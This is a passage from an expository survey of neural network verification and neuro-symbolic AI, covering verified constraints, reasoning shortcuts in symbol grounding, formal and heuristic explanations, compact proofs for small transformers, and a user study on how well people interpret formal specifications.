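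For more complicated rules, a compiler produces the formula as a circuit. The circuit only adds, subtracts and multiplies, so Manginas and colleagues attach it to the networks as extra layers. An ordinary neural network verifier can then bound *p* directly. They count an image as robust if *p* stays above 0.5 however the pixels change within a small limit ε. Suppose that within this limit, the probability of braking stays between 0.6 and 0.8, accelerating between 0.2 and 0.4, "red light" between 0.5 and 0.7 and "car in front" between 0.7 and 0.9. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.6 + 0.2·0.3·0.1 = 0.606, which proves robustness. The true minimum is 0.612, because the probability of accelerating must be 0.4 when that of braking is 0.6.

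Exact bounds on the symbolic part take much longer to find. The highest and lowest values of *p* occur when every probability is at one end of its range, so with n probabilities there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check. Manginas and colleagues compared exact bounds with interval arithmetic on a system that adds several handwritten digits. With five digits and ε = 0.001, they proved robustness for 76.67% of the test cases using intervals and 78.31% using exact bounds. With ε = 0.01, the exact method did not finish any five-digit case in 72 hours, which makes the looser bounds the better choice here.

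The driving experiment used 3,143 frames from ROAD-R, the dataset of driving videos with logical constraints. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per frame and proved robustness for 96.82% of test frames with ε = 0.00001, 82.64% with 0.0001, 6.21% with 0.0005 and none with 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004, so even the largest ε is a change of only a quarter of a step. Some of the failures may reflect loose interval bounds rather than a lack of robustness.

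More fundamentally, the constraint only relates the two networks' outputs to each other. If the first network misses a red light and the second accelerates, *p* is close to 1. Manginas and colleagues trained the first network on labelled red lights and cars, and its symbols were usually right (97.2% accuracy), but many hybrid systems have no such labels.

### From metres to input vectors

People state safety requirements in terms such as metres and doses, but a neural network verifier needs a constraint on the list of numbers that the network receives. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, calls the first setting the problem space and the second the input space. An embedding function converts one into the other, for example by scaling distances to lie between 0 and 1. Verifiers cannot handle the program around the network, and theorem provers, which check mathematical arguments step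 by step, cannot handle a large network, so the two parts need separate proofs. *Vehicle* calls the lack of a practical way to connect these proofs the "embedding gap".

Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, with a crosswind that changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A network receives the current and previous readings and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The car never leaves the road if the network satisfies this constraint:

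*if |current| ≤ 3.25 and |previous| ≤ 3.25, then |output + 2·current − previous| < 1.25*

If the car's velocity and the wind stayed the same, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last one, to 2·current − previous, and the network's output is added to that. The wind can shift the result by up to 1, and the sensor errors by up to 0.75, because the error in the current reading counts twice. The car is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre after the next step, which is still on the road. The next reading is then at most 3.25, so the same argument applies to every later step.

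Daggitt and colleagues built a tool called Vehicle that lets a developer write the constraint once, in metres. Vehicle translates it into queries for the verifier Marabou. In one query, Marabou searches for inputs x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625, with output y, such that 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75. Few people could tell that this query is about a road. If Marabou finds no solution to any query, Vehicle exports the constraint in its original form to a theorem prover, which uses it in the proof about the car.

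A later paper, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), completed the car proof in four theorem provers and added a medical example, in which a network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from a patient's age, weight, temperature, white blood cell count and current drug concentration. Marabou proved that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds a safe limit. A proof of about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq then showed that the concentration stays within the limit at all future times, provided each dose has time to peak before the next. This is a strong guarantee against overdoses, but it doesn't rule out underdosing, since a network that never gave any antibiotic would also satisfy it.

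The theorem prover accepts Marabou's result without checking it, although Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file so that the proof fails if someone retrains the network. The method also depends on having a formula for the embedding, which for the car is (distance + 4)/8. Pictures of pedestrians have no such formula, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is not easily applicable to computer vision.

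### Right action, wrong symbols

In a vision system, the network has to learn what the symbols mean, often from examples that show only the correct decision. Consider a car with the rule

*stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian*

and suppose the network has learned to swap the two symbols, so that it outputs "pedestrian" for red lights and "red light" for pedestrians:

| What is on the road | "Red light" | "Pedestrian" | Action | Correct action |
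|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | off | off | go | go |
| Red light only | off | on | stop | stop |
| Pedestrian only | on | off | stop | stop |
| Both | on | on | stop | stop |

Even with the two symbols swapped, the car always takes the right action, because "A or B" has the same value as "B or A". The system also satisfies its rule for every possible image. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the system satisfies its constraints and reaches the right decisions, but its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) points out that even an exhaustive training set would not rule out such a shortcut if the set labels only the actions.

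The problem appears when someone reuses the network with another rule. Suppose an ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. With the swapped symbols, it would stop at a red light on an empty road and drive on when a pedestrian is crossing. Checking that the ambulance obeys the new rule would not reveal the error, because its actions follow from its symbols. A tester needs at least one emergency image for which they know the correct action.

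The original rule allows many other shortcuts. The car should stop in three situations, and in each the network could output any of the three combinations of symbols that lead to stopping. This gives 3·3·3 = 27 possible patterns, only one of which is intended. Labelling the symbols for an image with only a red light rules out the swap but leaves nine patterns, including one in which the network outputs "red light" for everything that requires a stop. Training with both the original rule and the emergency rule, but without symbol labels, leaves four. These differ only in whether the network also outputs "red light" when there is a pedestrian, which doesn't affect the action under either rule. Labelling the symbols in all three situations leaves only the intended pattern.

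This count assumes that the network can learn any of the patterns and treats all images of the same situation alike. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* identifies four things that determine whether shortcuts can occur: the rules, the situations that the training data cover, the functions that the network can learn, and the loss.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler shortcut. A network reads three handwritten digits and learns only from the constraint that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this constraint perfectly by reading every digit as 0.

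### How often trained networks misread symbols

Even when a shortcut is possible, training may not produce one. Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, trained networks to read two handwritten digits, using only their sum as a label. They compared three training methods, running each from 100 random starting points. In seven runs of one method and six of another, the share of correct sums exceeded the share of correctly read pairs by at least 30 percentage points. This gap never appeared with the third method, which tries random pairs of digits that give the right sum. But when all the training pairs consisted of two identical digits, the gap appeared in ten of 100 runs with the third method and never with the other two, even though every run started from a well-trained network.

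A developer would notice these failures because the accuracy was poor. The networks typically read digits too high in some cases and too low in others, so the errors cancelled in only about half of the sums. Addition also gives the network a lot of information about the digits, since a sum of 0 is possible only if both digits are 0, and once the network recognises 0, a sum of 1 identifies the digit 1.

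Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, looked for cases in which a network misread at least one digit but the system still gave the right answer. In 40,000 evaluations on several arithmetic tasks, there were 94 such cases, and the correct answer in all of them was a product of 0. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digits are, so training never corrects mistakes in reading them. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as 0 had, all the cases involved a 7 instead. Independent misreadings at the networks' usual error rates would have produced about two thirds as many cases, so most of them were probably ordinary mistakes that the rule hid.

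Other rules can hide far more errors. In Xu's experiment with a rule about the colours, shapes, materials and sizes of two objects, twenty models made 20,223 errors that left the final answer correct. The experiment used synthetic prototypes instead of photographs, so the number is weak evidence of how often a real camera system would misread its symbols.

There is less evidence about driving. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) notes that a model for BDD-OIA, a set of driving images, can mistake pedestrians for red lights without making worse predictions. It adds that an ordinary network could similarly have a single filter that detects both.

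### Testing whether the rules fix the meaning

A developer can look for possible shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) examines how many ways of assigning meanings to a network's outputs satisfy all the constraints. If only the intended assignment does, there are no shortcuts.

In one of their examples, a network learns the digits 0 to 4 from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the meanings of 0 and 1. But the network could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, because 3 + 2 is also 5 and 3 + 3 is 6. This reading gives 2 and 4 the same meaning. If every digit must have a different meaning, only the intended reading remains.

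A quick way to test whether constraints fix the meanings of symbols is to swap two meanings and check whether the constraints still hold. The stopping rule fails this test because it still holds when "red light" and "pedestrian" are swapped. But constraints can pass the test and still allow other meanings. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only constraint is that each is one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings violates this constraint, but shifting all three does not, so the outputs could also stand for 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1.

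Takemura and colleagues therefore use a solver that excludes the intended assignment and searches for any other. In the worst case, this is as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution, but on eight benchmarks the solver took about half a second or less, with the search capped at 10,000 assignments. When it found shortcuts, a repair algorithm fixed the meaning of one output at a time until none were left. These are some of the results:

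| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts, meanings may repeat | Shortcuts, each meaning used once | Outputs fixed in repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 4 from four sums | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even and odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Two objects (CLE4EVR) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | repair failed |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| Driving (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

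For BDD-OIA, the algorithm had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules did not reduce the labelling needed in this test. These results may be too pessimistic, because Takemura and colleagues used constraints from only two to eight made-up examples for the object and driving tasks. A full training set could rule out many of the shortcuts.

The counts in the fourth column are also hard to interpret for these tasks. Xu points out that requiring each meaning to be used exactly once makes little sense for 20 separate yes-or-no detectors, or for two objects with two possible colours but three possible shapes. The same problem affects Takemura and colleagues' analysis of symmetries, which tests whether one relabelling of values turns each solution into another. Xu added dummy values to fit their definition to the two-object task, and found that symmetry failed to account for 90.91% of the pairs of solutions.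 When each attribute could have its own relabelling, symmetry accounted for all the pairs. The 90.91% figure also changed with the order in which a file listed the attributes.

The test is also limited to finding shortcuts that the rules permit, which a particular network may not have learned. In Xu's arithmetic experiments, twelve further answers allowed shortcuts in theory, but none occurred. Finding no shortcuts is therefore more useful than finding many, since it proves that a network that satisfies the constraints under the method's assumptions has the right symbols, while a long list of shortcuts only shows where to check.

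Developers can also try to make shortcuts less likely. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) found that how developers connect the rules to the network is critical to reducing shortcuts. The surest remedy is to label the symbols, but developers often use rules to avoid that labeling.

### Why explanations need correct symbols

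Bembenek and Murray distinguish two ways for a hybrid system to be right about an input. It is output correct if the final answer is right, and symbol correct if the network's symbols match what the input shows. If the rules are right, correct symbols guarantee a correct output, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a system that adds handwritten digits still outputs 8 for a 3 and a 5 if it misreads both as 4s.

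They argue that an explanation needs correct symbols. The system above would justify its answer with "4 + 4 = 8", which fits the output but not the picture. Proofs about the rules have the same weakness. It is easy to prove that a sum is at least as large as either digit, but if the symbols are wrong, the proof applies only to the digits that the network output, not to the handwritten ones. Replacing addition with subtraction makes the error visible, because 3 − 5 should give −2 but the system outputs 0.

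A training method that uses only the final answers cannot guarantee correct symbols in general. Suppose a system reads two handwritten bits and outputs whether they differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gives the right answer, so the answers can't be used to distinguish the usual reading from the reversed one.

The argument is convincing for explanations about the world, but "4 + 4 = 8" is still a true account of what the system computed. An engineer who sees it next to a picture of a 3 and a 5 knows that the error is in the network, not the addition. A passenger who can't see the road and is told that the car stopped for a red light will probably believe it, even if the network misread the light. So a misread symbol ruins an explanation only when the person can't compare the symbol with the input.

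### Explaining a decision in two stages

Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) make that comparison easier in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*. They first find a sufficient reason among the symbols, then the pixels that guarantee each of those symbols.

One of their systems reads two handwritten binary numbers and decides whether the first is greater. For 000 and 101, the answer is no, and the leading digits, 0 and 1, are enough to guarantee it. The first number is then at most 3 and the second at least 4, whatever the other digits are. The second stage looks for pixels only in the images of those two digits. The network can't have swapped 0 and 1 in this task, because it would then have read 111 and 010 and given the wrong answer.

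Another system finds the shortest path through a five-by-five grid while avoiding ghosts. To explain why the path has at least a certain length, the algorithm tries removing each ghost in turn and keeps only those whose removal would allow a shorter path. On average, the explanations involved 18% of the cells and 16% of the pixels, and took about eight minutes to compute with Marabou. When Paul and colleagues applied the heuristic tool SHAP to the whole system, SHAP took almost 21 hours and selected pixels from every cell.

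Much of this speed comes from classifying each cell separately, so that Marabou only has to analyse a small network with one small image at a time. The networks for the binary digits had two hidden layers of ten nodes. The method requires the network to classify each image independently, which a network that processes a whole street scene does not do.

Paul and colleagues state that if neither stage includes anything unnecessary, neither does the combined explanation. This seems to be true only for symbols with two values. Suppose a rule tests whether a digit is at least 5, and the network classifies an image as a 7. The second stage keeps enough pixels to guarantee a 7, although fewer might guarantee "7 or 9", which would be enough for the decision. The explanation is still correct, but some of its pixels may be unnecessary.

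For the car with swapped symbols, the first stage would identify "red light" as the reason the car stopped for a pedestrian. The second stage might highlight pixels on the pedestrian, which would reveal the mistake to anyone who looked. It might also highlight a few scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person, like the three white pixels that guaranteed a handwritten 0.

Marra and colleagues describe explanations from the symbolic part as faithful to the explicit computation, but point out that these explanations don't cover how the network produced its symbols. The pixel stage partly fills this gap by proving that certain pixels guarantee the output "red light". It doesn't show what the network computes from those pixels, or whether the network would output "red light" for the next red light in its input.

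## Does a verified constraint explain the model?

Researchers disagree about whether facts about a model's behaviour, such as which pixels guarantee an output, explain the model. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. A statement explains a model if it gives true, general information about what the model's decisions depend on, and people can understand and use that information.
2. A verified constraint gives true, general information about what the model's decisions depend on.
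3. People can understand and use verified constraints.

If all three are right, a verified constraint explains the model.

### Explaining by checking, or checking by explaining

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez come closest to making the whole argument. They call a query over all available images a global explanation, and they use the degree to which "if zebra, then striped" holds to show how important stripes are for the network's label. Ciravegna (2025) similarly argues in *On the Two-fold Role of Logic Constraints in Deep Learning* that developers with no rules to give a network can find out which logical constraints it already satisfies and use those to explain its predictions.

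Wagner and d'Avila Garcez include revising the model in explainable AI, which the argument above does not require. They complain that most explanation methods give users nothing to act on, and in their 2024 paper they describe merely identifying undesirable behaviour as "of limited value". A logical constraint does better by this standard because the user can train the network on a formula in the same language. But a formula can be useful for retraining even if checking it taught the user nothing about the model, so this advantage doesn't show that the check explained anything.

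Other researchers reverse the order and use explanations to make checking possible. In *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability*, Mileo (2023) proposes extracting knowledge from a trained network, validating it against common sense and expert knowledge, and only then using it to generate explanations for people. The zebra study partly follows this order too, since Wagner and d'Avila Garcez needed probes to find stripes in the network before they could check any rule about them. The higher-income rule could be checked without probes because income is already an input.

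### Three accounts of explanation

Verified constraints fit some philosophical accounts of explanation better than others. According to Carl Hempel, we explain an event by deriving it from general laws and the particular circumstances. We can derive the loan network's decision in this way. The network declines everyone with an income below 0.25, and this applicant has an income of 0.1, so the network declines this applicant. A law must also cover cases that never arise, unlike a coincidence such as "every coin in my pocket is silver". A proof covers every input in its region, including those that never arise, while a data check can miss exceptions outside the sample.

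Hempel's critics found derivations that don't explain their conclusions. We can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. "If zebra, then striped" has the same fault as an explanation of the label, because it derives the stripes from the label. In another example, a man takes contraceptive pills and doesn't become pregnant. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, but the pills are irrelevant. The condition on debt in "the bank declines everyone with an income below 0.25 and a debt of at least 0.8" is equally irrelevant. Sufficient reasons avoid this problem because they contain no unnecessary conditions.

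On James Woodward's account, an explanation must let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The higher-income rule lets us answer one such question, since it guarantees that an approved applicant would still be approved after a raise. But we can't use it to work out whether any raise would help a declined applicant. The network also declines everyone with an income below 0.25 and approves everyone with an income of at least 0.75. Together, these two constraints guarantee that raising an applicant's income from 0.2 to 0.8 would reverse the decision, whatever the applicant's debt.

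Woodward is concerned with interventions, in which someone changes one thing and sees what follows. A loan officer can easily change an income by retyping it. Changing only the stripes in a photograph is much harder, and a query over 3,000 photographs compares different animals rather than the same animal with and without stripes. To answer a what-if question about stripes, a tester would have to edit the images or, as TCAV does, the activations.

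Mechanistic accounts are the most demanding, because they require an explanation to describe a thing's parts and how those parts produce the outcome. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this idea to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithm that a network's weights implement, and the paper defines it as producing explanations that are causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, among other requirements. Constraints on inputs and outputs are falsifiable, since one counterexample refutes them, but they don't describe the network's parts or how those parts produce its outputs.

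| Constraint | Can we derive a decision from it? | Does it answer a what-if question? | Does it describe the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If income is below 0.25, decline | yes | only that debt makes no difference | no |
| Higher-income rule | only from another applicant's approval | only that a raise cannot lose the loan | no |
| Robustness around one applicant | yes, for very similar applicants | only for small changes | no |
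| If shark, then fish | only one label from another | no | no |
| If striped and horse-like, then zebra | roughly, since it rests on a data check | not unless someone edits the images | only that a layer contains the concepts |
| The loan network's first hidden node is on exactly when income exceeds debt | not by itself | yes, about the node | one part of it |

The first premise of the argument is closest to Woodward's account, because knowing what a decision depends on means knowing what would change it. Woodward's standard seems right for applicants and loan officers, who ask about decisions. Hempel's account would allow irrelevant conditions, and a strict mechanistic account would rule out every constraint in the table except the last. But the mechanism can matter a great deal to an engineer who has to predict what the model will do in new conditions.

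### A model that declines everyone

The loan network violates the constraint that the bank must decline any applicant with an income of at most 0.3 and a debt of at least 0.8. A model that declines everyone satisfies this constraint, and it also satisfies the higher-income rule. A regulator who saw only these two results would prefer the model that declines everyone, even though its decisions don't depend on the applicant.

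The simplest test for vacuous satisfaction exposes only one of these results. The higher-income rule applies to approved applicants, and a query would show that there are none. The other constraint passes the test because many applicants have a low income and a large debt, but it doesn't restrict the model's decisions about anyone else.

A tester can check whether a condition matters by deleting it from the constraint. If the constraint still holds without its condition on income, income isn't what makes it true. For the model that declines everyone, the constraint holds even with both conditions deleted. For the loan network, "decline everyone with an income below 0.25" becomes false without its condition, because the network approves an applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2.

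A constraint that narrowly fails is even more informative. If the tester raises the limit from 0.25 to 0.26, the constraint fails for the loan network, because an applicant with income 0.255 and debt 1.0 scores 0.51 and gets the loan. With the same debt and an income of 0.245, the applicant would score 0.49 and be refused. Together, the proof at 0.25 and the failure at 0.26 locate a boundary in the network itself, rather than one the tester happened to choose. They also show how a change in income would change the decision for this applicant. The model that declines everyone would pass at every limit, which shows that income has no effect on it.

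Replacing stripes with dots in the zebra rule would be a near miss of the same kind.

### How many constraints are enough?

A check answers only the question that someone asked. The loan network passes the higher-income rule, and nothing in that result suggests that more debt can help an applicant. Defenders of verification can reply that nobody should rely on a single constraint, and for the loan network a small set describes every decision. The bank approves an applicant exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

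*income − debt ≥ 0.5*

*income + debt ≥ 1.25*

*3·income + debt ≥ 2.5*

These follow from the weights. ReLU(a) is the larger of 0 and a, so the score is always the largest of four quantities: 0, income − debt, 2·(income + debt − 1), and the sum of the previous two. The bank approves when any of the three besides 0 reaches 0.5. The condition on income + debt makes the strange effect of debt obvious without anyone having to ask about it.

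By Woodward's standard, this set is an excellent explanation of the bank's decisions, because it answers every what-if question about income and debt. But the method doesn't scale. A network of the same form with n hidden nodes can need 2ⁿ quantities if it has enough inputs, so a complete description soon becomes as hard to read as the network. People can write a shorter, readable list, but it won't cover questions they didn't think of. Marra and colleagues add that a formula may not capture what its writer meant, so a model can provably satisfy the formula without doing what the writer wanted.

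### Two networks that agree on every applicant

Even a complete set of constraints on inputs and outputs doesn't determine how a network works. Consider a second network with four hidden nodes:

*score = ReLU(income) − ReLU(debt) + ReLU(debt − income) + 2·ReLU(income + debt − 1)*

This network gives every applicant with income and debt between 0 and 1 the same score as the original loan network. For example, with income 0.8 and debt 0.2, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0 + 0 = 0.6. But this network lacks the original's hidden node that is on exactly when income exceeds debt. So a description of the original's mechanism would be false of it, even though both networks satisfy exactly the same constraints on inputs and outputs in that range.

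A loan officer might not care about the difference between the two networks, since they give the same outputs for all current applicants. The difference matters if the bank starts lending to self-employed people and records a loss as a negative income. For an applicant with income −0.6 and debt 0.5, the original network outputs 0 and declines the loan. The four-node network outputs 0 − 0.5 + 1.1 + 0 = 0.6 and approves it. An engineer could have predicted this from the mechanism, but not from the constraints alone, which were verified for incomes from 0 to 1.

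Training can also produce such differences. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that models with similar training and performance may have learned significantly different weights. Constraints on hidden nodes can distinguish such models, but writing those constraints requires already having some idea of what the nodes do.

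### What a proof can add

A proof may contain information about the mechanism that the constraint does not. The earlier proof of the higher-income rule relied on a higher income never lowering either term of the score. That proof fails for the four-node network, because ReLU(debt − income) can fall as income rises. The proof for this network instead uses the fact that ReLU(income) + ReLU(debt − income) always equals the larger of income and debt, which can't fall when income rises. The two proofs show that the networks satisfy the same rule for different reasons.

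Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, developed a method for extracting such information from the proofs that verifiers produce automatically. They start with a proof that small changes to an image do not affect its label. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, the verifier has calculated an interval that contains all the neuron's possible outputs. Their algorithm, SuPFEx, disconnects some of these neurons from the output and checks whether the verifier can still prove the property. It discards as many neurons as it can while keeping the property provable, and keeps those that seem most important based on the size of their weights and intervals.

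In the loan network, bounds on the hidden nodes show that two robust approvals have different reasons behind them. For the applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2, if each figure can be wrong by up to 0.05, the first hidden node, ReLU(income − debt), outputs between 0.5 and 0.7. This guarantees approval without the other node. For the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.7, if each figure can be wrong by up to 0.02, the first node outputs 0 and the second, ReLU(income + debt − 1), outputs at least 0.26. The second node's weight of 2 makes the score at least 0.52, which also guarantees approval. The first approval depends on income being well above debt, while the second depends on a large total of income and debt, which is a poor reason to lend someone money.

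Banerjee and colleagues tested networks trained in four ways, using 500 test images for each. These are the results for handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.02:

| Training | Images with a proof | Neurons in the last hidden layer | Neurons kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 297 | 256 | 2.2 |
| Against PGD attacks | 410 | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| Certified | 482 | 128 | 5.8 |
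| Attacks and certified training combined | 447 | 250 | 7.4 |

They then mapped which pixels most affected the most important neuron in each proof. For the ordinary networks, these pixels included parts of both the background and the object. Certified training removed most of the background from the maps, but also some meaningful parts of the object. Training that combined attacks with certification gave the clearest pictures of the object. Two networks can thus satisfy the same robustness constraint for the same image even if one proof depends on the background and the other on the digit.

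This is good evidence that robustness alone doesn't explain a classification, but weaker evidence about the effects of training. Banerjee and colleagues compared the maps by eye, on representative images, and the digit networks differed in size as well as training. The few remaining neurons also may not be the reason for the original network's robustness, because the verifier proves a property of the smaller network left after SuPFEx disconnects the others. The result shows that the remaining neurons are enough to keep the label the same, but the disconnected ones may still affect the original network's output.

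When interval arithmetic and a more precise verifier could both prove a property, they agreed on the most important neuron in at least 97.87% of cases for every type of network tested.

### Shorter proofs and better explanations

Gross and colleagues started from an understanding of the model's mechanism and used it to write a proof. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The constraint was a lower limit on the model's accuracy across all 16.8 million possible sequences.

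The researchers first worked out how the models find the largest number. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each number in the sequence contributes to the output. In these models, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest one dominates, and the model copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues used more or less of this knowledge to write 102 kinds of proof, which fall into three groups:

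| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Use the division of the model into separate paths | 95.31% | about 2²⁵ |
| Use the full account of the mechanism (a typical good result) | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |

The proof that runs the model on every sequence gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. The next proof needs about four million times fewer calculations, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on how these models combine numbers. If a model is right on certain simpler versions of a sequence, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the full sequence. The shortest proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. Even when these proofs were equally long, their guarantees were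 tighter for models that followed this pattern more closely.

All these proofs concern the same property, so whatever explains the models' success must be in the proofs themselves. A proof's length relative to the strength of its guarantee seems a reasonable measure of how much understanding it contains. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) develops this point and presents compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

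However, Gross and colleagues already understood the models before they wrote the proofs, and they report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. This is better evidence that explanation makes verification possible than that verification explains a model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes later proofs for transformers that perform modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock) and more general group operations. More detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand, which the paper calls the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. It explores whether a crosscoder, a tool that learns to represent a model's activations with a small number of active features, could help.

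Small errors are another obstacle. A description of a network's mechanism leaves out minor effects that look like noise, and a proof must cover the worst way these could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In a deep network, such errors could accumulate across many layers.

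### Explanations without proof

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that helped fund Gross and colleagues' work, concluded from it that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that many facts hold because no special structure prevents them, and that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though that is the obvious estimate if we treat the digits as random.

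A heuristic explanation of a network works in the same way. Researchers assume that the parts of the network are unrelated until someone finds a connection, then revise the estimate. The Alignment Research Center tried this on the transformers that find the largest number. Its estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the guarantees were, because it approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Unlike a correct proof, however, a heuristic estimate can be wrong because of a connection no one has found.

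To compare explanations, the Center counts bits of surprise:

*total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation*

Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of input values. Anyone can verify the constraint "the output is always true" by trying every combination. But if each output could as easily have been "false", 256 "true" results amount to 256 bits of surprise, and trying every combination does not reduce that surprise.

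A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. This takes 1 bit to specify and leaves 256·log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, of surprise, for a total of about 107. The full explanation is that the lower half of the circuit computes the opposite of the upper half, so the last gate computes "X or not X", which is always true. Specifying the matching pattern of gates takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

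The full explanation also proves the constraint that the 256 separate checks establish. The difference between 256 and 23 bits therefore measures what a proof can add to a verified constraint. The 256 checks are still useful to someone who only needs to know what the circuit will output.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, presents the underlying conjecture that if sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. Such an algorithm would be especially valuable for rare failures, which a sample of ordinary size will usually miss.

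There is now some evidence for the conjecture in a simple case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) introduces a method that does substantially better than sampling for wide, untrained networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network's layers without running the network on any particular input (Alignment Research Center, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*). Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, so success with them would be much stronger evidence.

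These explanations may be useless to a human reader. *Competing with sampling* states that an explanation could be as large as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". An algorithm would read it instead. The Center calls this "full, algorithmic understanding", in contrast to the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers want. Such an explanation fails the standard in the argument's first premise, however accurate it is. Verified constraints are supposed to do better here because they are short and their symbols have names.

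### Can people use formal constraints?

Researchers often claim this advantage without testing it. Michel-Delétie and Sarker note that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic (a logic for statements about time) as interpretable. None of the 25 relevant papers had tested this claim on anyone other than its own authors.

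Siu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 62 adults, some from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and others from research groups that specialise in formal methods. The participants learned the rules of a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. They then saw a starting position and a specification for the blue team's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet the specification. Each participant judged 30 cases and was paid for every correct answer.

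Participants got an average of 13.6 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50% on average.

Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering all the plans. This mistake is a serious problem for verified constraints, because a person who makes it will think a constraint guarantees more than it does.

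Participants preferred specifications shown as indented English text to those shown as formulas or decision trees, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez suggest natural-language tools for people who find logical queries difficult. Such tools could help someone write a query, but this experiment gives little reason to think that a translation is enough to make the query's consequences clear.

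People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28) and scores within this group varied a lot. The 13 most familiar participants were also highly confident, and no less so when they were wrong.

Earlier studies that Siu and colleagues summarise found better results on easier tasks. Students on a formal specification course correctly interpreted symbols in the specification language Z 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. In another series of experiments, computer scientists trained in Z sometimes relied on everyday language habits instead of logic, particularly by reasoning informally about the real things a formula referred to. Names such as "zebra" and "pedestrian" may therefore make a constraint pleasant to read but lead people to assume more than the formula contains.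 If the network has learned a reasoning shortcut, the names will mislead them further.

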